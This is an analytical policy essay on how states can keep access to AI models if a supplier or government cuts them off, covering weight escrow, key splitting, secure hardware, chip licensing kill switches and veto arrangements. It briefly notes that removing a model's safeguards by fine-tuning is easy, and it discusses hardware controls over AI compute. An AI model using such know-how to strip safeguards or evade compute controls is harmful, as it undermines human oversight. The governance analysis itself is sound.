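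The pledge is also narrow. It applies to an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and Microsoft could argue that sanctions on a single customer are not covered. It also doesn't clearly cover informal pressure. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed without an order it could have contested. Chavez notes reporting that Microsoft had warned the International Criminal Court to disconnect its prosecutor or lose service entirely. A customer in that position may give in before anyone brings a legal challenge.

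Still, the pledge has some value because it commits a company with excellent lawyers to pay for a case that a foreign customer might struggle to bring in an American court. Microsoft has sued the US government before, including four times during the Obama administration. An official who expects a public lawsuit may also hesitate to issue a legally weak order.

### The code in Switzerland

Microsoft also promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required it to suspend services, European partners would have the legal right to use that code to keep the services running. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel's progress report doesn't mention the repository but describes a partnership for emergencies with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP.

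The agreement Delos and Microsoft signed in November 2025 covers the possibility that sanctions restrict Microsoft's services in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances* reports that Delos could then use the necessary Microsoft code to serve affected customers from its own cloud.

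To restore customers' email in a crisis, Delos would need not only the code but also enough servers, engineers who understood the code, and the customers' data and encryption keys. Arvato Systems, Delos's operating partner, warns in *National cloud providers announce increased cooperation* that moving customers to Delos would be complex and slow and wouldn't cover all of Microsoft's services. It calls the agreement a "theoretical safeguard" whose practical details remain undefined.

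Any copy of the code would also become less secure over time, because without Microsoft's updates the partner's engineers would have to find and fix flaws alone. Delos has promised that its cloud can run for at least a few months without updates, according to heise online's *Despite dependency and data protection risks*. That would easily get customers already on Delos through a cutoff as short as the one in June. If the cutoff were permanent, those months would give them time to move elsewhere, much as running at low power gave Tarapur's operators time to find French fuel.

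The US government might also threaten the partner. SAP has a large US business to lose, and a contractual right to use Microsoft's code would not protect it from American penalties.

Microsoft's announcement mentions its code but not the weights of AI models, some of which belong to other companies. A European partner might therefore restore a ministry's documents and email but not its AI assistant. Placing the weights in escrow could fill that gap.

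### What would keep running

Many companies now sell cloud and AI services as "sovereign". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main products of five American companies and a selection of smaller firms. It concludes that the American products give customers more control in some respects but often change the form of customers' dependence without ending it. The researchers' institute at Stanford receives money from four of the five companies, which makes this fairly critical finding more persuasive.

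The table compares several of these services. The last column gives estimates based on who owns, runs and updates each one, because no government has yet ordered any of them to stop.

| Service | Owner | Staff | Updates from | What would probably keep running after an order to the US company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, with people in Europe approving engineers' remote access | Microsoft | Nothing, unless a partner took over |
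| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries | EU residents, later only EU citizens | Amazon | Unclear, because local staff could run it but Amazon could tell them to stop |
| Bleu, France | Orange and Capgemini | French operator | Microsoft | Existing services, until the lack of updates made them unsafe |
| S3NS, France | Mainly Thales | French operator | Google | The same as Bleu |
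| Delos, Germany | SAP | Delos and Arvato Systems | Microsoft | Existing services, for at least a few months |
| Disconnected clouds from Google or Microsoft | Varies | Security-cleared local staff | Google or Microsoft | Installed software, and any AI models stored on site |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Often a national telecoms company | Local operator | Nvidia | The chips, and any models stored on site |
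| OpenAI for Countries data centre | Varies | Varies | OpenAI | The chips, but probably not OpenAI's models |

In a cutoff, who can switch the service off matters more than where the data is stored. A customer of Microsoft's public cloud can make its data unreadable to Microsoft by holding its own encryption keys, but the keys don't help if Microsoft closes the account. A locally owned operator such as Bleu offers better protection, because an order to Microsoft wouldn't directly bind the French staff who run the servers.

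Disconnected systems should keep working longest after a provider cuts off access. They run on the customer's premises without a link to the provider's network, and some have no internet connection at all. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel say AI models can run this way on a customer's own machines. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that some supposedly isolated systems may still depend on the American provider in hidden ways. Customers should test such a system by disconnecting it for a few weeks before they rely on it.

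Few customers may want to pay for this protection. When the magazine c't surveyed Germany's sixteen states in 2024, at least six planned to use Microsoft's ordinary cloud products. Delos would cost more for the same services, and the states remained cautious about it even though Chancellor Olaf Scholz had personally promoted it.

The EU may require some public bodies to switch providers. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, from infrastructure located in the EU to a supply chain free of foreign interference, and would require public bodies to use higher-level services for sensitive work. Chavez considers this incomplete because a European-owned service may still run on American chips and software.

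### Is switching suppliers enough?

Ren Ito, co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, thinks countries should worry less about owning AI. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026), written while the two Anthropic models were offline, argues that a government that can switch easily between several frontier models is hard to coerce, because withdrawing one of them would achieve little. Ito also wants governments to develop the expertise to test models themselves, so that they know which substitutes are good enough.

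The June order partly supports his argument. It affected two models from one company, and a customer that had prepared could have switched to OpenAI or Google the same evening. Switching is also a good response to price rises, technical failures and bankruptcies.

Having several suppliers works less well against a government. Suppose a state has three suppliers, each with a 5 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year is about one in 8,000. But if all three are American and there is a 4 per cent chance that Washington orders them all to stop, the chance of losing all three is at least 4 per cent, and adding a fourth American supplier wouldn't bring the risk of a total cutoff below that. Leicht's view is therefore the safer one for a state that fears Washington rather than a particular company.

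A supplier from another country reduces this shared risk, but Chatham House warns that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all three sides suspicious, especially if defence is involved. Making the different systems work together also takes skilled staff. Chatham House advises governments to set money aside and negotiate contracts with alternative suppliers in advance. Those contracts should reserve computing capacity, because the remaining suppliers could run short if many customers switched at the same time.

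### A weaker model at home

A domestic developer that stays somewhat behind the frontier could keep basic services going. Leicht supports this as long as governments don't mistake it for a route to the frontier. Governments may be tempted to protect the company by making ministries and businesses use its inferior products. He jokes that French civil servants start meetings by struggling with a home-grown substitute for Zoom, then switch to the phone.

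The fallback may also get worse when the country needs it most. Some developers keep up cheaply by copying methods from the leading models or training on their answers, and they would have less to copy if the leaders restricted access. Doing all the research independently costs almost as much as building a frontier model.

If a state has accepted limits on AI development, its agreement might forbid it from keeping a domestic model as a fallback. The contract would have to cap that model's capability and raise the cap as the frontier advances. Otherwise, the permitted fallback would become less useful every year.

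### Open-weight models and China's levers

Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper than developing one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For most office work, a three-month delay matters little.

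The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the July tests of the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws.

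Running such a model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. A government that wanted to serve thousands of officials would need to install many times that number of chips before the cutoff.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people usually assume. Leicht had asked what would keep Chinese companies releasing them once other countries depended on them. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology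 that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft is milder than the American order of June, and Beijing may never use it against customers abroad. But a recipient that turned to Chinese models to escape Washington's control would also have to consider Beijing's control.

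American open-weight models are an alternative for countries that don't want to rely on China. CNAS (2026) recommends that the US export programme offer them to governments worried about sovereignty, because the models keep running without access to American servers. A country could keep copies of both Ergo and a Kimi model on its own machines, though the US or China might restrict the next version.

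## Model weights held in escrow

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, but escrow could give a recipient a fallback closer to those models than an open-weight model would be. The developer would leave a copy of the weights with a third party, the custodian, which would release them only if the recipient lost access. Until then, the developer would keep control of the model.

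Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for weight escrow between states. Companies do sell a version of it, and Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, a vendor's page, lists model weights among the things a deposit can cover. Microsoft has promised a similar repository for code in Switzerland, but it apparently would not include model weights. The other parts of a scheme for states would have to come from research on verifying AI treaties and protecting weights from theft.

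### Ordinary software escrow

Software escrow protects a business whose supplier might fail. *Software escrow why bother and what about SaaS and escrow*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the developer deposits its source code with an escrow agent. If the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, the agent gives the code to the customer, who can then keep the software running.

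Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), a model contract for software that runs on the developer's servers, gives the developer 20 business days to deposit the code, the encryption keys and instructions for rebuilding the product. The developer must deposit again after each new release. Either side can order a test of the deposit. If the deposit is incomplete, the developer pays for the test and has 30 days to replace the deposit. To obtain the code, the customer sends the escrow agent a sworn statement that one of the events listed in the contract has occurred. If the developer doesn't object within ten business days, the agent hands over the code within ten more.

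An objection stops the release of the weights until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides. The escrow agent has no duty to find out who is right, limits its liability to one year's fees, and can resign with 60 days' notice. A business that fears its supplier's bankruptcy might accept these terms, but they would give a state little protection against another state.

The release events include insolvency, closing the business and failing to support the product, but not a government order. techUK (2024), a British trade association, publishes similar terms. A customer could argue that a developer obeying an export ban has failed to support its product. The contract would then give the developer another ten business days to fix this, so even an uncontested release could take six weeks, longer than the June cutoff, which lasted nineteen days.

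A second contract, Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, adds the login details for the cloud accounts where the software runs. The logins would help a customer if the supplier went bankrupt, but not if the cloud provider was under the same government order as the supplier.

### Depositing a model

Besides the weights, an AI deposit should include the software that runs them, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Without these, the recipient would get a model that behaved differently from the one it had been using.

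A developer could deposit a weaker model than the one it serves, and the recipient might not find out until it needed the copy. To check for this, the custodian could compare a hash of the deposited weights with a hash of the weights in service. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The custodian could get a trustworthy hash from the developer's data centre by using the certificates described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which rely on security hardware in the chips to confirm what a computing cluster is running. Developers may serve several versions of a model at once, so the custodian would have to match each one.

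The custodian could also put the same questions to both copies and compare the answers. It would need to run the deposited model without being able to steal it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Britain's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They put Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that hides its contents from the rest of the machine. The institute did not see the weights, Anthropic did not see the questions, and the evaluation took under two hours. Each side could approve or deny the computations, so an escrow contract would have to remove the developer's right to refuse. Otherwise the developer could block the check.

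The developer would encrypt the deposited weights so that whoever stored the file could not use it without the key. The recipient could then keep the encrypted file, and release would require only a short key, so nobody could prevent it by stopping a shipment of disks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests encrypting weights so that only specified devices can decrypt them, which would make a stolen key less useful.

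Proposals for AI treaties already include similar locks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a new model during training and the developer can't deploy it until an oversight body grants a key. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes that the developer and a verifier each add a lock, so that neither can read the model until it reaches a neutral data centre for checking. These locks are meant to stop a developer from using a model too soon. A supplier that kept its own lock on an escrowed copy could block release by doing nothing, so it would have to hand over its key when it made the deposit.

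### Splitting the key

A custodian that holds the whole key is an obvious target for political pressure and theft. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, divides the key among several custodians. Suppose any three of five should be able to open the deposit. The developer chooses a random parabola

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

where s is the key, and gives each custodian a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore s. With only two points, every value of s remains possible, so two custodians learn nothing by pooling their shares. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic modulo a large prime, but the principle is the same.

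The number of shares required affects two risks. In this invented example, each of five custodians has a 0.2 probability of refusing under pressure to release its share when it should, and a 0.05 probability of being compromised, so that a thief obtains its share. All these events are independent. If three shares are needed, wrongful blocking requires at least three refusals, which has a probability of

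10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

| Shares needed | Wrongful blocking | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 67% | Almost nil |

The recipient wants a low threshold and the supplier wants a high one. If a cutoff is certain, and theft would do as much harm as wrongful blocking, requiring two shares is best. If theft would do ten times as much harm, requiring three is better. Requiring all five to agree would protect the supplier very well, but the deposit would probably stay locked when the recipient needed it.

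Real custodians are unlikely to be independent. Suppose Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan hold the shares. All five depend on the United States for defence, and it could press them all at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this pressure makes all five refuse. Otherwise, each refuses independently with a probability of about 11 per cent, which keeps its overall chance of refusing at 20 per cent. The risk of wrongful blocking with three shares needed then rises from 5.8 to 11 per cent. With one share needed, it rises from 0.03 to 10 per cent, so lowering the threshold from three shares to one barely reduces the risk. Thefts can be correlated too, for example if all five custodians use storage devices with the same flaw.

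*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper about a Chinese system for identifying AI agents, raises the same problem with splitting a key among bodies appointed by one state. It calls their independence "institutional, not mathematical".

Custodians with different allies would be harder to pressure together, but the supplier might trust them less. If the supplier assumes that one of the five is already passing its share to a rival, the risk of theft when three shares are needed rises from 0.12 to 1.4 per cent.

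### Who certifies a cutoff?

Weight escrow would need a much quicker decision than the nuclear fuel bank, where the IAEA's director general judges whether a state's supply has failed.

If the recipient could trigger release by declaring that it had been cut off, it could take the weights whenever it liked. If the supplier had to confirm the cutoff, it could refuse. A better trigger would be one the custodians could measure. They might send test requests through the recipient's accounts every hour and release the weights if nearly all of them failed for 72 hours. The supplier could not prevent the release by giving a different reason for the cutoff. The custodians would still have to check that the recipient had paid its bills and was not blocking the requests itself. The test also might not detect that the supplier had quietly switched the recipient to a weaker model.

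Safety recalls are a harder problem. If a recall counts as a cutoff that triggers release, escrow could hand over a model just after the supplier had found it to be dangerous. The supplier couldn't monitor its use, and the recipient could remove its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says this takes fine-tuning, or extra training, on relatively few examples. But if recalls don't count, a supplier can avoid release by calling any cutoff a recall.

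One compromise would be to release the previous model during a recall. In June, that would have been Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use. The contract could also allow a recall of up to 30 days, after which the supplier would have to show the custodians evidence of the danger or let them release the newer model. The June order lasted less than 30 days. A third condition might be that the supplier's own citizens lose the model too, since a government that restricts only foreigners may have other motives. In June, it would have been unclear whether this condition was met, because the order named only foreigners but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

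Even with a clear trigger, the custodians might not be legally free to release the weights. Sending controlled weights abroad is an export, and American controls also apply when someone passes American technology from one foreign country to another. Washington could license the deposit and the later release together, but it could also revoke the licence. It might then sanction custodians that went ahead, as it sanctioned the International Criminal Court over other matters. A private escrow agent would probably obey the US government. A group of states bound by treaty might not, but they would risk a serious dispute with Washington to help another country.

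### Chips and staff to run the model

Woodward and Rogoyski call possession of weights "necessary but not sufficient" for a fallback. Kimi K3's developer recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more AI chips. A state would need such a system before the cutoff to run an escrowed model of similar size, because the supplier might stop selling chips at the same time. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Before any cutoff, its owner could use it to run open-weight models.

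They also advise governments to practise switching critical work to a fallback. For an escrowed model, this would mean a supervised drill in which the custodians briefly unlock the weights and then remove them. Without drills, the recipient might discover only during a crisis that the software is incompatible with its chips.

Escrow London's first template also requires the developer to list staff who know how the product works. If a government ordered the developer to cut off access, those people would be working for the developer, so the recipient's own engineers would need training in advance. The developer might worry that this training would reveal its trade secrets.

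### Can a recipient run weights without copying them?

Suppliers would find escrow easier to accept if the recipient could use the released weights but not copy them. Confidential computing is the most developed way to attempt this. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, and the hardware can prove which code is running there. But Gekker and colleagues say that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

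The recipient would also have the machines in its own building. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks. Their draft standard aims to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires enclosures for the weights on a network with no outside connections, two people for sensitive work, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. The industry task force behind the draft hopes to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029.

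The limit on outgoing data would help protect a released model from theft because answers are much smaller than weights. If the connection could carry only enough data to send 1,000 officials 200 bytes of text a second each, smuggling out the 1.4 terabytes of a compressed Kimi K3 would take 81 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. But in an escrow release, the thief may be the government that controls the building. It could remove the limit unless the custodians kept inspectors there, and it could expel the inspectors.

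Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. This is another problem for escrow, because a custodian that relied on American security clearances would be less independent of Washington.

Gekker and colleagues propose a device called a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. The recipient could send it questions and receive answers, but could not run other software on it. They think a complete module is probably several years from production. Even then, the recipient could train another model to imitate its answers, and they regard preventing this as an unsolved problem. API customers can already attempt this, though the provider can watch for it and close their accounts.

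Other researchers have tried to protect the weights without special hardware. One prominent scheme, TaylorMLP, publishes a transformed version of part of the model that gives the same answers but runs up to eight times slower. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets out formal tests for such schemes and shows how to recover TaylorMLP's original weights. Cryptographic methods that keep weights hidden during computation offer stronger guarantees, but are orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally.

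A developer can also lock the model so that it gives nearly random answers without a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) reports that adapting a locked model to new work often breaks the lock, and proposes a lock that survives updates. Such a lock might protect the deposit from thieves, but the recipient would also have the key after release.

Custodians could instead run the model jointly, with each holding only part of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the parts periodically so that those collected at different times no longer fit together. Doing this every 30 seconds slowed the model by only 3 per cent. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched parts needed at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train the model from scratch. But the experiments used models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, a tiny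 fraction of Kimi K3's size. If five states each held a part with no duplicates, any one of them could also stop the service, as in the last row of the key-splitting table.

For now, a supplier should assume that a capable state could copy any weights released to it, and treat the release as permanent. Even before release, the deposit gives thieves another place to attack and makes inspection harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining weights to a few sites so that inspectors can monitor all use of a model. An agreement that combined limits on AI development with escrow would have to balance easier monitoring against guaranteed access.

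### A stored model falls behind

A model held in escrow falls behind as other models improve. Raschka calculates that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a general-purpose model held in escrow for longer than that might be no better than a free download. A deposit would stay useful for longer in cybersecurity, where the gap is wider.

Depositing each new version would keep the escrowed copy current. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September, so custodians of its weights might have needed a new deposit about every three months. A supplier that expected to cut off a recipient could stop making deposits beforehand, so the contract could treat a missed deposit as grounds for releasing the latest deposited copy. After a permanent cutoff, the recipient would still get no later versions.

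The supplier also loses less if someone steals an older deposit. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, after two years a rival could match the deposited model with about an eighth of the computing power it would have needed originally. A supplier might therefore offer to deposit only older models. But if they are older than the time lag between closed and open models, the recipient gains almost nothing, because open models can already match them.

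### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

Patell and Guest discuss the reverse arrangement, in which the supplier backs its promise by putting its own assets at risk abroad. Their subject is American restraint towards rivals, but the same arrangement could support a promise of access. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

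Using chips as the deposit helps with their first objection to escrow, that nobody knows when the supplier should get its assets back. If the deposit were money, the supplier could wait for repayment and then break its promise. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the supplier could still use them.

The size of the forfeit is a second difficulty. A large forfeit may be politically impossible, but a small one won't deter a supplier with much to gain, especially as the supplier grows richer. Patell and Guest suggest raising the forfeit over time and using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A forfeit of chips would need regular additions anyway, because chips lose value as faster ones appear.

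Patell and Guest also worry that an aggressive United States could take the chips back by force. The host might destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on another country, so the United States would have to strike both at once. War is an unlikely response to a dispute over AI access. The supplier might instead disable the chips remotely, if they had that feature, before cutting off the recipient. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept an escrow arrangement today.

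The choice of host matters too, because almost any country would want to keep the chips. A neutral host that had to destroy them would have less reason to invent a breach, but the recipient would get nothing to replace its lost service. If the recipient hosted the chips, it could use them to run the escrowed weights after a cutoff, but it would also have more to gain from falsely claiming a cutoff.

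## Chips that no single state can switch off

A recipient that holds a copy of the weights and the chips to run them could still lose its AI if the chips need an operating licence and the issuer refuses to renew it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists kill switches, offline licensing or both in six of them. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a single Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying.

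Other researchers have looked for ways to divide this power among several states. The most detailed designs come from a three-part report of April 2025, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, introduces the technology, called flexHEG.

### A second processor in a sealed case

One of the two things a flexHEG device adds to an AI chip is a guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. For example, it can count the operations used to train a model and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the model. The owner might use the processor only to prove such claims, but in a stricter version it also blocks computations that break a set of rules.

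The second addition is a tamper-resistant enclosure around both processors. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and use it as an off-switch.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a dead man's switch, which stops a chip unless permission keeps arriving. If the chip instead waited for a signal to stop, its owner could block the signal by unplugging the network cable. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control some essential function. To renew its permission, a circuit generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The circuit checks the signature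 and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the work. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the random number is different each time. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

Licences can travel by any route, including by courier, so cutting a recipient's internet connection would not be enough to stop its chips. A recipient could also ask for a large allowance in advance. But in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a blackout could wipe out six months' allowance and leave the recipient unable to restart without new licences.

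### One signature out of several

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the report, suggests that a licence could be valid if any one of several major states signed it. A chip would then stop working only if all of them refused to sign. This takes little extra engineering, since the chip only has to store each state's public key and accept a signature that matches any of them. Petrie's design fixes the keys in the circuit during manufacture, so no state could later remove another's key.

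Suppose the signing states are the United States, China, India, France and Japan, and the United States stops licensing Brazil's chips. France could license them instead. Signing would cost France almost nothing, far less than supplying Brazil with new chips, although the United States might threaten France with sanctions. If the signing states were five close American allies, they might all refuse, as might five allied custodians of an escrow key, so Brazil would be safer if at least one signing state were a rival of the United States.

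The same rule would protect Brazil if it had broken the agreement. If Brazil trained a forbidden model, France might keep licensing its chips to protect a trade deal, and the other four states could not use the licences to stop Brazil. The licences would not restrain the five signing states either, since each could license its own chips. The switch would work only on chips that no major power wanted to protect, such as those held by terrorists. Washington would be unlikely to accept the arrangement as a way to enforce its export controls, because China could license any chips that smugglers brought in.

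Requiring more signatures makes it harder to protect a violator but easier to cut off an innocent recipient. However many signatures are required, the chip cannot detect whether a recipient has cheated or merely annoyed a powerful government.

Another reason Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign is that a thief with a single working key could issue unlimited licences. Under the any-one rule, a thief could try to steal a key from any of the five states. By dividing its key among several agencies, each state could reduce this risk without giving the other states a veto.

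### Permissions that nobody can withdraw

Aarne and Petrie also consider making some permissions permanent. Certain authorities would approve a specific workload, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place, and the chip would always be able to run it, even without a licence. This fits the usual access bargain well, because the recipient has agreed to stop training frontier models but wants to keep using them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which most chips that run finished models would never need a licence, and only developers would apply for one. If the signing states then stopped issuing licences to a recipient, its researchers would have to stop work, but its tax office could keep using the models it already had.

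Permanent approval is risky because people may discover what a model can do long after its release. If American officials had approved Claude Fable 5 as a permanent workload at its launch, chips abroad would have kept running it after the jailbreak became known. A cautious authority would probably approve only older models with a long safety record, which recipients can most easily replace with an open-weight model. States would also have to agree on who could grant approvals. A state that could approve its own workloads could permit itself almost anything, but requiring unanimous approval would let any one state block a useful model.

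The recipient also needs the model. Under what Aarne and Petrie call controlled deployment, the developer sends weights that only particular flexHEG devices can decrypt. The recipient can then use the model privately but can't extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. If the enclosures withstood tampering, this would solve two problems with escrow. The supplier could release the model without giving it away, and nobody would have to certify that a cutoff had happened, because the recipient would have the model from the start.

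The model would be shared permanently, but the chips might not keep running. If the chips also needed an operating licence, the model would stop when the licence expired, so the recipient should insist that the shared model be on the list of permanent workloads. The recipient would also need the right to move the model to replacement chips as the original ones failed.

Chips could in principle enforce sharing by blocking a newly trained model from running until the developer had shared it with certain other states. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to do without a trusted third party similar to an escrow agent. They expect that states would more likely enforce sharing by other means, and that the developer might charge a market price.

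### When the rules expire

If the guarantee processor enforces rules, someone has to be able to change them as AI develops. Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement gives this power to a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Every approver must sign each update, so any one of them can block a new rule. Smaller states might form a bloc and share one seat.

Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. Without a deadline, owners who preferred the old rules could ignore the new ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the report, describes a similar method in which each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. Shorter deadlines bring changes into force sooner but make more work for the people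 who run the data centre.

Because updates expire, every flexHEG chip will stop within three months if the approvers can't agree on the next one, even if nobody orders a cutoff. A single approver can cause this by doing nothing. Most governments would hesitate to do so, because their own companies' chips would stop too. But Aarne and Petrie point out that an approver might secretly have found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign and disable only its rivals' chips.

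They propose letting some of the approvers extend the current update when the whole group can't agree on a new one. In the simplest version, one signature is enough, which protects recipients in the same way as the any-one licence and has a similar weakness. If the approvers learned of a new danger and all signed stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips couldn't detect that a newer update existed. Requiring a majority for an extension would prevent this, but with only three approvers, two could threaten to let the third's chips lock.

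Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, although a state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. Or each approver could keep its signing key in a device that would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the device's details to future research.

A chip could also revert to a permanent set of baseline rules instead of locking. These might allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips, along with the approved workloads. How much this helps a recipient depends on what the baseline allows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A government with 10,000 chips would be left with the equivalent of 100, which for most purposes is a cutoff.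 If the baseline let the government run its existing models at full speed, it would lose little, even if it had broken the rules.

The approvers couldn't force owners to fix a security flaw in the baseline, because the power to change the baseline would defeat its purpose. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rules to be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices, though they might come later. A recipient that bought the first generation could therefore get devices with an off-switch but no baseline to fall back on.

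Future rules are another risk. If a supermajority could make rules, the other states could slow down a type of chip or a model that mainly one state used. Updates can also change who approves later updates, so a recipient with a say today might lose it. Restrictions on future rules would help, but an unfair rule is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to reject it. A ratchet, which allows the rules only to become looser, might be a feasible restriction. It would protect recipients from later governments, but would leave the approvers unable to respond to a danger they hadn't foreseen.

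### Mutual vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also discuss the opposite of the any-one licence, an arrangement in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. This power is meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to ask the leaders to slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie don't expect the blocs to use it regularly.

| | Any one state can license a chip | Each bloc can disable the others' chips |
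|---|---|---|
| Who can cause a cutoff | All the signing states together | Any bloc |
| What happens to a violator | It keeps running if one signing state protects it | It stops if any bloc objects |
| How a recipient can answer a cutoff | Not through the chips | By disabling the supplier's chips, if its bloc agrees |
| Main danger | Cheating goes unpunished | Blackmail, or a quarrel that stops everyone's AI |

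A veto would give a recipient something to withhold if the supplier broke its promise. If Washington stopped serving Europe, Europe could stop licensing American chips. But the threat might be hard to believe, because shutting down data centres that serve American hospitals would be far out of proportion to a dispute over API access. A small state outside the blocs would have no veto, and more governments than before could disable its chips.

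A veto would be less dangerous if it covered only chips used for AI research. Aarne and Petrie suggest this approach, with chips that run existing services following baseline rules that prevent their use for research. A recipient that had given up frontier development would then keep its services even if the major powers blocked each other's training runs. This assumes that the guarantee processor can reliably tell research from ordinary use. A veto on only the training runs that advance the frontier would be narrower still, but harder to build.

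### Would the major powers keep to the agreement?

These protections would do little if the states behind them left the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this possibility with two rival blocs. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it to gain a lead in AI. If one breaks it, the other also abandons it once it finds out, and the two race for dominance.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both, such as a major war or losing control of the AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*. If it doesn't, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

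*W*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1

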